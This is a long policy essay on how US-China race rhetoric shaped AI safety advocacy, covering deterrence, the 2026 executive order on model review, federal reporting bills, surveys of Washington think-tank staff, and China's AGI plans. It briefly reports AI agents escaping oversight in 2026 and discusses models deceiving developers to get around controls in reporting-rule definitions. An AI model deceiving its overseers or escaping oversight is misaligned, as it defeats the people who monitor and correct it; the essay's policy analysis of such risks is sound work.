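Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves study but could fail in several ways. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without huge data centres, leaving saboteurs with no obvious target. If AI makes projects very hard to hack, missiles will be the only remaining threat, and one false report about a data centre could start a war. Deterrence also works only if both governments already believe that superintelligence is dangerous or decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence or a race carries the greater risk of nuclear war.

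The proposal also conflicts with Amodei's. His plan depends on China tolerating a US lead of perhaps two years while American companies work on safety, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". If they are right, the United States can safely hold only a small lead, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a small lead over a hostile rival leaves very little room for caution.

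## The case that security language keeps safety work alive in government

Amodei's argument gives people who fear an AI race a reason to want an American lead. A simpler explanation is that they adopted security language without changing their aims, because officials act on security threats and distrust talk of safety.

### Why an advocate might change the words

An official who hears that AI might help someone break into a hospital's computers can call several departments, but none is obviously responsible for AI that might escape human control. Both warnings can lead to the same test, because it is useful to know how well a model attacks networks whether the attacker is a criminal or the model itself. Advocates can therefore argue for the test by mentioning only the criminal, without lying.

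Mentioning China may work even better. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Sacks was criticizing other people's habits. Chhabra came closer to describing his own when he recalled how officials had explained the 2022 chip controls. Amodei said only that he had long wanted an American lead and hadn't talked about it. Neither described presenting a fear of losing control of AI as a fear of China.

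If only the vocabulary changed, the old aims should reappear once it is safe to state them. By September 2026 some groups were stating them plainly. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and more than a dozen other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that the most advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity" (ARI 2026). They based their case on that summer's incidents with AI agents and on whistleblowers' accounts, and asked for binding standards set by government and compulsory, independent audits. They gave national security half a sentence and did not mention China.

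One signatory was the Alliance for Secure AI, whose chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, had praised a draft federal bill in June for its focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control (Roll Call, 2026). So a group with "secure" in its name can still care about those risks. The letter is weaker evidence about people who had argued for an American lead, because it doesn't show that any of the signatories had done so.

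Warnings about hackers and weapons also lead officials to a different response than warnings about China do. Officials who fear that a new model could attack banks will naturally want to examine it, while officials who fear losing a race to China will see that as a delay.

### The China argument against regulation

Companies were citing competition with China to resist regulation before most safety-minded people had said much about China in public. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In a later essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

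In 2024 Andreessen's firm paid for the website used to tell Californians that SB 1047, their state's safety-testing bill, would help China. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The website is evidence that opponents expected the China argument to persuade people, but not that it persuaded Newsom. California and New York have both since passed laws on the most advanced models, so the veto didn't hold off state regulation for long.

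The next attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. Arbel and Tokson collect the arguments for it. The head of a technology trade group called it "important in the race against China", and advertisements warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand". The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. Congress did not enact the moratorium.

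Some companies combined arguments about the race with arguments about national security. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that state rules might weaken both American competitiveness and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and for a national framework "focused on protecting national security". The companies were seeking relief from binding rules in the same language a safety advocate might use to ask for a testing programme.

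Anthropic's submission shows how hard it is to keep the two uses apart. Anthropic asked for the government testing that safety advocates want. It also supported the effort to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance" and wanted the government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment". Someone can favour both faster deployment and strict tests, but an official who dislikes regulation could quote the passages on dominance and barriers and leave out the tests.

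That is roughly what happened in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which discourages states from regulating AI but orders CAISI to test Chinese models. The race framing therefore helped preserve some government testing, especially of foreign systems, in a plan that otherwise aimed to remove rules on American ones.

The plan's language may also have hurt safety advocates in China. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out, and a Chinese participant remarked that its opening line, which declares a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is slight evidence, but it fits what we would expect from a security dilemma.

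### *Mutually Assured Deregulation*

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, gives the fullest account of this drawback in an August 2025 article. Abiri calls the underlying idea the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up oversight of AI to win the race and plans to write the rules later from a position of strength. Abiri accepts the goal of national security and asks whether giving up regulation achieves it, while other critics say there is no race or that cooperation would be better.

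Sacrificing regulation for speed makes sense only if regulation slows companies down a lot and the speed gained without it produces a lasting lead. That speed must also do more for national security than the missing rules would have done.

Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Those figures overstate how close the two countries were if all good models score well on the tests used. CAISI's later estimate that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind is a better measure of the gap. But an eight-month lead is still too little to justify permanently giving up safety rules. A lead in chips may last longer, though dropping safety rules does little to protect it.

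To assess the burden of regulation, the article cites a review of many studies which concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. The comparison works well for rules about testing and disclosure, and is supported by Scott Alexander's estimate that such rules would add one or two per cent to the cost of a model. The comparison works less well for a rule that a company must prove it can control its AI. Carmakers had some idea of how to make a cleaner engine, but nobody yet knows how to prove that a superintelligent system is under control. A strict rule of that kind might stop development for years, which could be good but would not be a small burden.

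Abiri answers the last question by looking at three periods, a scheme borrowed from Amodei's Senate testimony of 2023:

- In the near term, AI makes cyberattacks and disinformation cheaper. Rules on disclosure, liability and the origin of content would limit both.
- In the medium term, AI could help small groups make biological weapons. Governments could require companies to test models for this and DNA suppliers to screen orders.
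- In the long term, companies may build AGI that they can't control. Competition pushes them to deploy it early, and deregulation removes the means of stopping them.

In each period, dropping the rules makes the country less secure. If an American company releases a model without checking whether it can help someone design a virus, Americans may die. Doing the check would give China no advantage.

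Amodei's testimony can be used to argue both for and against regulation. Abiri takes from it a sequence of threats that supports regulation, but also criticises it for encouraging acceleration, because Amodei warned that an American pause would "hand over its power" to adversaries. People who describe AI as a grave threat to national security give a reason to regulate it, but they also give a reason not to if they add that a rival must not get it first.

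The article's weakest claim is that deregulation is mutual. Its main Chinese example is a set of rules on generative AI from July 2023. The final version dropped the draft's licensing requirement but kept security assessments, algorithm filings and the duty to uphold "core socialist values", so generative AI was still regulated, though less strictly than the draft proposed. Abiri concedes that the evidence about the Chinese government's motives is circumstantial, because its internal debates are closed to outsiders.

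The article also goes too far in saying that deregulation "guarantees" the deployment of AGI that nobody can control. Governments can reverse course, and the Trump administration partly did so within a year of the article's publication.

### The executive order of May and June 2026

The reversal began with a security threat, as banks and government officials grew worried about AI's ability to find flaws in the world's software. Scripps News reported that administration officials spoke repeatedly of Anthropic's Mythos model. The White House drafted an executive order for a voluntary system in which developers could let the government examine a powerful new model up to 90 days before its release. The draft explicitly stated that it created no licensing requirement.

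President Trump was due to sign it on Thursday 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". He said the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead". *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the fullest account of the cancellation.

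Other people gave other reasons. Some of those who spoke to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives couldn't attend. A source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". ("Doomers" is a dismissive name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe.)

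David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called him that morning. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, Sacks warned that voluntary reviews could become mandatory licensing, slow American companies down and give China the lead. Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who then ran xAI, also spoke to Trump in the day before the ceremony. But a person familiar with OpenAI's position told Semafor that the company supported the order.

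China was therefore the stated reason for the postponement, but it may not have been the real one. A president who dislikes regulation would find the China argument convenient whether or not he believed it.

The remark about doomers is some evidence against the tactical explanation. The order dealt almost entirely with cybersecurity, and most of it required the government to strengthen its own defences, yet at least one hostile insider still saw it as the work of people who fear catastrophe. Security language may persuade undecided officials, but it can't hide an idea's origins from opponents who already know them.

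Trump signed the order 12 days later, on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to a leaked draft. The largest change was to the government's review period, which fell from 90 days to 30, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Under the issued text, that period ends when the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", who may get it before the public does.

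The race argument therefore delayed the order and may well have cut its review period by two-thirds, but did not stop it. Michigan Public attributes the administration's change of mind to the arrival of more powerful models, which had "spooked" some federal officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly belonged to a faction that took the risks seriously. The administration also faced pressure from its own supporters. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others on the pro-Trump right had asked for mandatory testing.

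This is the best case for saying that a security argument was decisive. Fear of cyberattack got a reluctant administration to act despite the race argument for holding back. But advocates' choice of words probably mattered less than Mythos did. A model that could find serious flaws in banks' software would have worried the Treasury whatever anyone called the problem.

The order also shows what safety advocates give up when they rely on one security threat. It covers models based on a secret test of "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was only moderately good at hacking but very good at deceiving its developers could fall outside the scheme. The order rules out any licensing requirement, so companies can decline to take part. Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that this administration will go no further than voluntary cooperation. They accept that early access has drawbacks, including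 later releases and giving officials the power to favour some companies, but they think the cyber threat justifies them.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, was comfortable with the word "safety". Roll Call (2026) reports that he supported the order as a safety measure and wanted to go further. His bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would make reporting and monitoring compulsory through an Energy Department testing programme.

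### Reporting rules and the bills of late 2026

In October a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their systems. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

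SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on AI in September. They later agreed on deadlines at a meeting with the task force, and the White House published them in December. Each company is to hire an outside auditor and form a team to "monitor model safety" by the end of that month, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

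An intelligence official is overseeing work that safety advocates have wanted for years, which fits the idea that security bodies can keep such work going. But the White House now calls the work "safety", 18 months after Lutnick removed that word from CAISI's name. If officials use the word themselves, advocates have less need to avoid it.

Reporting rules show why the wording of a law can matter more than the wording of a speech. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would have overridden some state laws for three years and required companies to report "critical safety incidents" even if nobody had been hurt. But *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, found that the draft's definition left out a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, which the state laws include. The omission is minor to someone who worries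 about criminals, but someone who worries about loss of control would consider such deception one of the most important things to report.

The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, put deception and loss of control back on the list. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, evidently thought he needed to argue for it on grounds of both safety and competition. He said it would protect Americans from "catastrophic risk" and keep the United States "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

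*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | The least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards |
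| MONITOR Act, from Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow if the government asks for them |

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Eighteen months earlier, the House had voted to suspend such laws for a decade.

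The SAFE AI Act is the best evidence that keeping CAISI alive under a new name was worth the compromise. The Act would let CAISI limit how quickly a company's models improve and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. In effect, CAISI could forbid AI research that runs without people. Congress could give those powers to a new body, but assembling a staff with experience testing frontier models would be harder.

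Congress hasn't passed any of the bills, so it is too early to say that security arguments have worked here. The SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer, and most of it would take 18 months to take effect. The change in mood also followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped oversight. Those incidents let advocates talk about loss of control directly, as something that had already happened.

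The race argument also persisted. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they wanted to slow the pace of AI development. Trump refused, treating AI leadership as a contest with China, and his allies called the executives' concerns overblown or self-serving, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Amodei had wanted a lead over China so that American companies could slow down without falling behind, but when he asked for the slowdown, Trump answered that the lead took priority.

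### Would industry have used the argument anyway?

Defenders of security language can reply that people concerned with AI safety did not cause any of this. Companies that want fewer rules will use whatever argument works, and the China argument was already working in 2018, before CSET opened. Technology companies have also used it to oppose antitrust law and to seek looser copyright rules, where people worried about AI catastrophe had not promoted it first.

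Some of the timing supports this case. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on the same day in January 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks used R1 to defend the decision after the fact, saying it showed that Trump had been right.

The people who used the race argument in 2025 also saw little value in what people concerned with safety had added to it. Aschenbrenner and Amodei had argued that AGI was near and might decide who dominates the world. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", yet the administration he worked for made winning the race central to its policy.

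Critics reply that safety-minded people may have lent respectability to the argument that regulation would help China, even if they did not invent it. A senator can discount that argument as lobbying when it comes from a company that would have to obey the rules. When someone who fears that AI could kill everyone says that China must not get ahead, it sounds more like a reluctant admission. Amodei's statement that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down is the sort of line an opponent of regulation would want to quote.

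The defenders are probably right that industry would have made the argument anyway. It is harder to know whether it would have been as persuasive, but three kinds of evidence would help.

Researchers could count how often letters, speeches and testimony against AI bills since 2018 cite Amodei, Aschenbrenner, CSET or other safety-minded sources. The defenders' case is stronger if those citations are rare and the arguments of 2025 closely resemble those of 2018, while the critics' case is stronger if lobbyists began to rely on safety-minded authors after 2022.

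They could also compare AI with antitrust or privacy, where companies mention China but people concerned with AI risk have mostly been silent. If the China argument spread just as fast in those debates, people concerned with AI risk can't have contributed much to its success in the AI debate.

The most direct test would be an experiment with legislators' staff. All would read about the same testing bill, described to some as protection against losing control of AI, to others as a defence against cyberattack, and to the rest as a way to stay ahead of China. Researchers would then ask whether they supported the bill and, separately, whether they wanted to override state AI laws. If the tactic works without side effects, the cyberattack and China versions should raise support for testing without changing support for overriding state laws. If the critics are right, the China version should also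 make staff keener to override state laws, and more so when the message comes from a safety researcher than when it comes from a company. Staff face no consequences for their survey answers, so researchers would also need to check how the legislators later voted.

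## The case that institutions shaped the beliefs

People who favour the capture explanation doubt that many people can talk about China as a tactic without their own beliefs changing. They argue that people concerned with AI risk went to Washington to change its policy, and that years of ordinary work there altered their views.

### "After spending a bunch of time in DC"

Ben West had helped to moderate the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. In November 2024 he wrote there, in *Ben_West's Quick takes* (2021), his running thread of short posts, that he used to find it "a bit silly and self important" to worry that talk of powerful AI might trigger an arms race. He had doubted that defence leaders would listen to "random internet charity nerds", but the reception of *Situational Awareness* changed his mind.

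A congressional commission had just called for a Manhattan-style programme to acquire AGI. Michael Dickens thought it could not have been listening to effective altruists, most of whom oppose arms races. He checked its witness list for people close to the movement and found only two testimonies, both from CSET, neither of which clearly supported a race on a quick reading. He suggested that most effective altruists might be on the opposite side of the issue from the policy staff and company leaders.

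Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, agreed. He had the impression that people "mostly adopted" the view that the United States must beat China "after spending a bunch of time in DC". His best explanation was that seeming friendly to China is a serious disadvantage in governance work. He thought Washington was especially unreceptive to anyone who believed both that AI would be very powerful and that beating China to it was not urgent. He added that he was not sure, and he accepted that there are reasonable arguments for beating China.

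That disadvantage would be greatest for safety-minded people. An official who sees AI as an ordinary technology can be relaxed about Chinese AI. But someone who says that AI could decide who dominates the world, and that there is no hurry to build it before China does, has to explain that the winner probably couldn't control it either. In a short meeting it is easier to leave that explanation out, and people who do so often enough may come to see it as less important.

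Another commenter, AGB, remembered the history differently, recalling that arguments for beating China were much more common among effective altruists two to four years earlier and were the mainstream position just before ChatGPT came out. Ben West said that this was not his experience. AGB cited an August 2022 post in which Scott Alexander, who writes from outside Washington, called China "the biggest problem" with regulating AI in America. Alexander also doubted that the two countries could reach an agreement. AI policy people he knew asked whether that was really harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point. One blog post can't show what a movement thought, but in this one the outsider was more worried about China than the policy people were, which is the opposite of what we would expect from Habryka's account.

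### Hiring and promotion

A survey of safety-minded people before and after they took jobs in Washington would do much to settle whether those jobs changed their views, but none seems to exist. The closest study is *Under Pressure*, by Cerny and Truex (2024). In 2023 they emailed 7,841 people at 102 think tanks and other non-governmental foreign policy and security organisations, but only 495 (6.3%) completed the survey. They also interviewed 55 professionals. They asked about China policy in general, not about AI. Both researchers also say that the public associates them with less confrontational views of China.

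Many of the interviewees thought that taking a tough line on China was the safest way to get ahead. People who hoped to serve in government chose their words more carefully than people who had given up on it. Senior colleagues advised younger ones to protect their reputations, and one respondent had heard a warning not to look like a "panda-hugger". A young researcher who comes from AI safety and wants a career in government has good reason to take that advice.

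The same pattern could arise without anyone changing their mind. Cerny and Truex saw an "obvious sorting process" in which people moved towards institutions that shared their views. Some of the less hawkish interviewees were thinking of leaving the profession, and the study couldn't systematically reach people who had already left. Even a modest difference in departure rates adds up. Suppose a field starts with 50 hawks and 50 doves who never change their views, and each year 5% of the hawks and 10% of the doves quit. After ten years, about 30 hawks and 17 doves remain, making the field 63% hawkish.

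Dickens similarly argued in the forum discussion that people who found AGI companies must already believe that building AGI is the right thing to do, so their views aren't necessarily evidence of how running a company affects a person.

### The price of seeming soft on China

About 22% of the respondents said that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China. Of the 75 examples they described, 60 involved pressure to be more hawkish. Respondents who disagreed with the prevailing view reported pressure more often. The rate was 34% among the least confrontational quarter of respondents, compared with 16% among the most confrontational quarter.

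Cerny and Truex tested whether pressure changed what people said by promising half of the survey's respondents anonymity and asking the other half to type in their names. Across the whole sample, this made little difference to people's answers. The researchers had predicted that asking for names would make junior staff more hawkish, but it did not. Senior staff who gave their names did express somewhat colder views of China.

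Among the people who reported pressure, however, those who had given their names were more hawkish than those who had not. On several questions, including whether the United States must quickly contain China, the difference was a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale. That is a large effect for a survey, but this analysis was exploratory. Cerny and Truex asked about pressure only at the end, so typing in a name could have influenced who reported it. People with friendlier views of China were also more likely to quit when asked for their names, which could by itself make the named group look more hawkish. Cerny and Truex say their checks suggest the opposite, that the dropouts make the effect look smaller than it is.

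The anonymous answers weaken the capture explanation. Most respondents disliked the Chinese government, but only about a third agreed that the United States had to contain China rapidly, and more than nine in ten opposed declaring a new Cold War. If working in Washington reliably turned people into hawks, we would expect its professionals to give more hawkish anonymous answers than these. The study is stronger evidence that people adjust what they say than that they change what they believe.

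### Writing for a security audience

Outright censorship was rare in the study. In one case, a respondent's superiors suggested changing a paper to make China sound more threatening than the respondent believed it was, and the respondent refused. Much more often, people with moderate views adopted the language of threat to get a hearing. They opened by saying that China was a serious challenge before making their own point. Some organisations avoided the word "engagement" or described their existing programmes as work against the China threat. Cerny and Truex call this "discourse mirroring". Their more hawkish interviewees did not report having to do the reverse.

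Mirroring can support this explanation as well as the tactical one, because listeners may take a colleague's tactical statements as evidence. An interviewee guessed that colleagues who are at five on a ten-point scale of hawkishness talk as if they were at seven. If a newcomer believes them, settles at seven and also adds two points when she speaks, the next newcomer will hear nine. Belief would then rise by two points with each generation of staff without anyone learning anything new about China.

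The chain would break wherever newcomers discount what they hear, and most interviewees said they could speak frankly with close colleagues. Still, Cerny and Truex suspect that many professionals think the field is more hawkish than it is. Cerny told The Wire China that because everyone uses more confrontational language, people may seem more confrontational than they are.

Security audiences also ask questions that are hard to answer reassuringly. One interviewee recalled a campaign against American cities buying Chinese metro carriages, on the grounds that they could carry spying equipment. An analyst can say this is unlikely but can't rule it out. Similarly, a researcher who doubts that China has a secret AGI project can only report not having found one.

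Biden's senior officials were apparently blunter about China in private than in public, whereas people merely exaggerating for effect should sound calmer in private. Amadori and colleagues quote more of the Axios report on background conversations with these officials, who also discussed ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but were "unusually blunt in private" about keeping China from winning. A background conversation with journalists isn't fully private, but this is some evidence that the officials meant what they said. It doesn't show whether their surroundings or good arguments had convinced them.

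### Funding and contracts

A foundation that cares only about AI catastrophe may end up paying for work on China if policymakers mostly want to hear about China. One of Cerny and Truex's interviewees said that funders want to know whether a think tank can influence policy before they give it money. According to the interviewee, influence depends on good relations with policymakers, and a researcher who criticises both parties has little chance of looking influential.

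Open Philanthropy was in a position to shape these beliefs. According to Transformer, besides CSET it funded RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during Biden's presidency. This doesn't show that a grant changed anyone's opinion, since Open Philanthropy could have chosen people whose views it already liked.

The financial motive is clearer where a company sells to the military or an investor bets on an AI boom. Several of Cerny and Truex's interviewees attributed some exaggeration of the Chinese threat to the military's need for money. Aschenbrenner's hedge fund reached $45 billion before a "spectacular implosion" in July 2026, according to Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026).

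### Movement between think tanks, government and companies

When the same people write a policy at a think tank, carry it out in government and defend it at an AI company, they may rarely meet a colleague who thinks the policy was a mistake, even after changing jobs. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* describes how race rhetoric went from an occasional talking point to an "increasingly institutionalized position", backed by joint initiatives between government, the military and technology companies.

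The best-known accusation about these connections appeared in Jacobin, an American socialist magazine, in February 2024. In *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, Jacob Davis wrote that the 2022 export controls "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET. He pointed to the officials who had moved from CSET to the White House.

Davis had been more cautious the year before, in Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023). Longtermists think that protecting the far future is one of the most important moral tasks. Davis concluded that if they had not produced the controls directly, the policy "at the very least bears the stamp of their enthusiastic approval". He relied on congressional testimony, job histories and similarities between the official rule and CSET's papers. The testimony and job histories are public and mostly hold up. The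 similarities are weaker evidence, because the passage he cites is about supercomputers, nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, which defence officials would have known about without longtermists.

The slant is plain from the headlines, and Davis also applies the label "longtermist" too broadly. Commenters on an EA Forum post about *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* disputed whether Eric Schmidt counts as a longtermist merely because he worries about AI risk. Habryka found the article "quite biased" but thought some of its basic claims made sense.

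Davis also describes the opposite of capture in Jacobin, saying that effective altruists brought a hawkish policy to the government, whereas Habryka says that working around government made them hawkish. Both could be true of different people. CSET could also have absorbed Washington's views by hiring former officials. One of the CSET fellows Davis names was a senior export control official at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017. But if Davis is right that CSET's researchers had made up their minds before they arrived in the White House, working there can't have changed their views much.

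### CSET's work against exaggerated fears

CSET's early research fits poorly with both accusations. A forum commenter called Dicentra remembered CSET under its first director as "very anti-escalatory towards China". According to Dicentra, CSET's researchers showed that Chinese AI was less advanced than was widely believed in Washington, and effective altruists took part because they thought false fears were making an arms race more likely. An organisation that only wanted to please hawks would have had little reason to tell them that the threat was smaller than they thought.

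Other evidence supports this recollection. CSET published the warning that arms race rhetoric tends to run ahead of the technology. Habryka, who disagreed with Dicentra about much else, was grateful for Helen Toner's efforts to dispel hawkish views. When Saif Khan testified to the Senate in favor of export controls in March 2021, he also recommended looking for ways to work with China "to build confidence and avoid races to the bottom".

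Habryka replied that the export controls were a central example of hawkishness, because the main motive in everything he had read about them was to beat China in AI. Dicentra answered that some supporters liked the controls for holding China back without bringing the United States closer to AGI.

CSET's researchers corrected Washington's overestimate of China while helping with its plan to constrain China. The two were compatible, since a country that is behind is easier to keep behind. The correction counts strongly against the idea that CSET just told officials what they wanted to hear. It is weaker evidence against a subtler kind of capture, in which researchers report the facts honestly but adopt their audience's view of how to use them.

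### Classified briefings

A researcher who gains a security clearance may see intelligence about China that former colleagues can't. If the intelligence is good, it is reasonable for the researcher to change their mind. But few people can check it, and the officials who select it may have their own reasons for wanting a strong policy. The researcher may also start to discount outside critics because those critics haven't seen the evidence.

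Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats. Altman's reported 2017 claim to intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" shows that a company seeking money can also give doubtful information to intelligence agencies.

There is no public example of a safety-minded person who adopted the race framing because of a classified briefing. Classified briefings are therefore the weakest of the proposed pathways, though secrecy would hide even good examples. Outsiders also couldn't tell such a case from a reasoned change of strategy without seeing the briefing.

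### *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*

Institutions might also change what people accept as safe enough. Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, colleagues at the AI Now Institute, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that this is happening with AI in defence. Khlaaf had previously criticised the renaming of Britain's AISI.

Khlaaf and West begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr distinguished the amount of risk a society will tolerate from the threshold at which someone must act to reduce it. He thought engineers should measure the risks and democratic institutions should decide which to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. He did this work during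 an arms race with the Soviet Union, so they see no reason why competition with China should require lower standards.

Safety engineers still use numbers like these. On one common scale, a protective system at the lowest level may fail up to 10% of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level no more than 0.01%. Khlaaf and West contrast these limits with AI companies' promises that their models will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", which include no number and no definition of catastrophe.

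Khlaaf and West call the wider pattern "safety revisionism", meaning that AI developers keep the vocabulary of safety engineering but change its meaning. A safety case, for example, is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. Khlaaf and West say that Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to help set its targets, when they should show whether a system meets a target that someone else has set. A military buyer who sees the term may assume that the usual checks have been done.

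Fear of losing to China makes these looser standards easier to accept, because slow testing itself starts to look dangerous. Khlaaf and West's main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate generative AI for defence. They say it tested models' general capabilities instead of their fitness for specific military tasks. It ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", even though the Navy's chief information officer had advised against operational use of commercial models.

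Khlaaf and West explain well how standards could fall while everyone involved still says "safety", but they offer weaker evidence of capture. They don't follow anyone's beliefs over time, and they place much of the blame on AI companies and AI safety organisations for bringing arms race arguments to the military. They also complain that nobody had set a numerical threshold for AI, so they don't identify one that fell because of China.

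They also treat loss of control as speculative, and a safety-minded reader will disagree. That position was easier to hold in April 2025 than after the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped oversight. Traditional safety engineering works best when engineers know what a system is for and how it can fail, and they know neither about a general-purpose AI that may pursue its own aims. Testing such a system for dangerous capabilities may be a poor substitute for a proper safety case, but nobody yet knows how to write one for it.

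### What capture predicts

Capture, selection, reasoned change and tactical language can all produce a think tank full of people who say America must stay ahead of China. Each explanation leads us to expect something different of the individuals.

| | Capture | Reasoned change | Tactical language | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the view appears | After joining the institution | After new evidence or arguments, in any job | When speaking to officials | Before joining |
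| What the person says in private | The same as in public | The same as in public | The old view | The same as in public |
| After leaving for a job without those pressures | The view gradually weakens | No change without new evidence | The old language returns quickly | No change |
| If good evidence shows that China is not racing | Little change while colleagues hold firm | The urgency falls | The private view was never urgent | Depends on the person |

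Only capture predicts that two people who start with the same view and read the same evidence will come to disagree if one joins a defence think tank and the other a university computer science department. Neither would be able to point to a fact that the other had missed.

Institutions could also have shaped beliefs by persuading people who never worked for them. A possible example is a commenter on the EA Forum post *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, who reported becoming more hawkish after reading a report from CNAS, a Washington think tank, but admitted lacking the expertise to endorse it.

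Anyone using the capture explanation also has to say in advance which institution did the capturing. *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) reports that Washington's national security experts objected when the Trump administration resumed sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China in 2025. Their objections count against the explanation if capture means following the government's line, but in its favour if capture means following the views of fellow experts.

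## Whether China is racing to AGI, and how far behind it is

If China is racing the United States to AGI, the people who adopted the race framing may simply have noticed what China was doing. Whether they were right depends on what China is trying to do and how far behind it is. These are separate questions, because a country can be a few months behind the leader without aiming at AGI, or aim at AGI with too few chips to build it.

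### The congressional commission's evidence

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan-style AGI programme, and one of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the commission's report for evidence of this and found none. The report has 793 pages and 344 endnotes but mentions AGI only a handful of times, always when recommending that the United States build it.

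Lovely also found that the commission referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI a model rather than a company. The commission could still be right about China despite these basic mistakes, but since its job is to study the country, it would surely have published any unclassified evidence it had of a Chinese AGI project.

China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 doesn't show that it is racing to AGI. The plan set a target of a trillion yuan for the country's AI industry, which Lovely found was only a little more optimistic than later commercial forecasts. That is an ambitious industrial policy, but AGI as its believers imagine it would be worth far more than a trillion yuan. Lovely accepted that a plan from 2017 was a poor guide to what Chinese leaders privately wanted seven years later.

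### What Beijing plans for

The AI+ Initiative of August 2025, China's most comprehensive national blueprint for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Like the Internet+ plan of 2015, it aims to spread a technology through existing industries, and its most urgent goals are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries that adopted electricity late still benefited from it, so officials who think of AI this way have less reason to fear coming second.

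The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, commits China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Unlike the goal in the 2017 plan, this commitment has no date or sum of money attached. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine that overtakes humanity.

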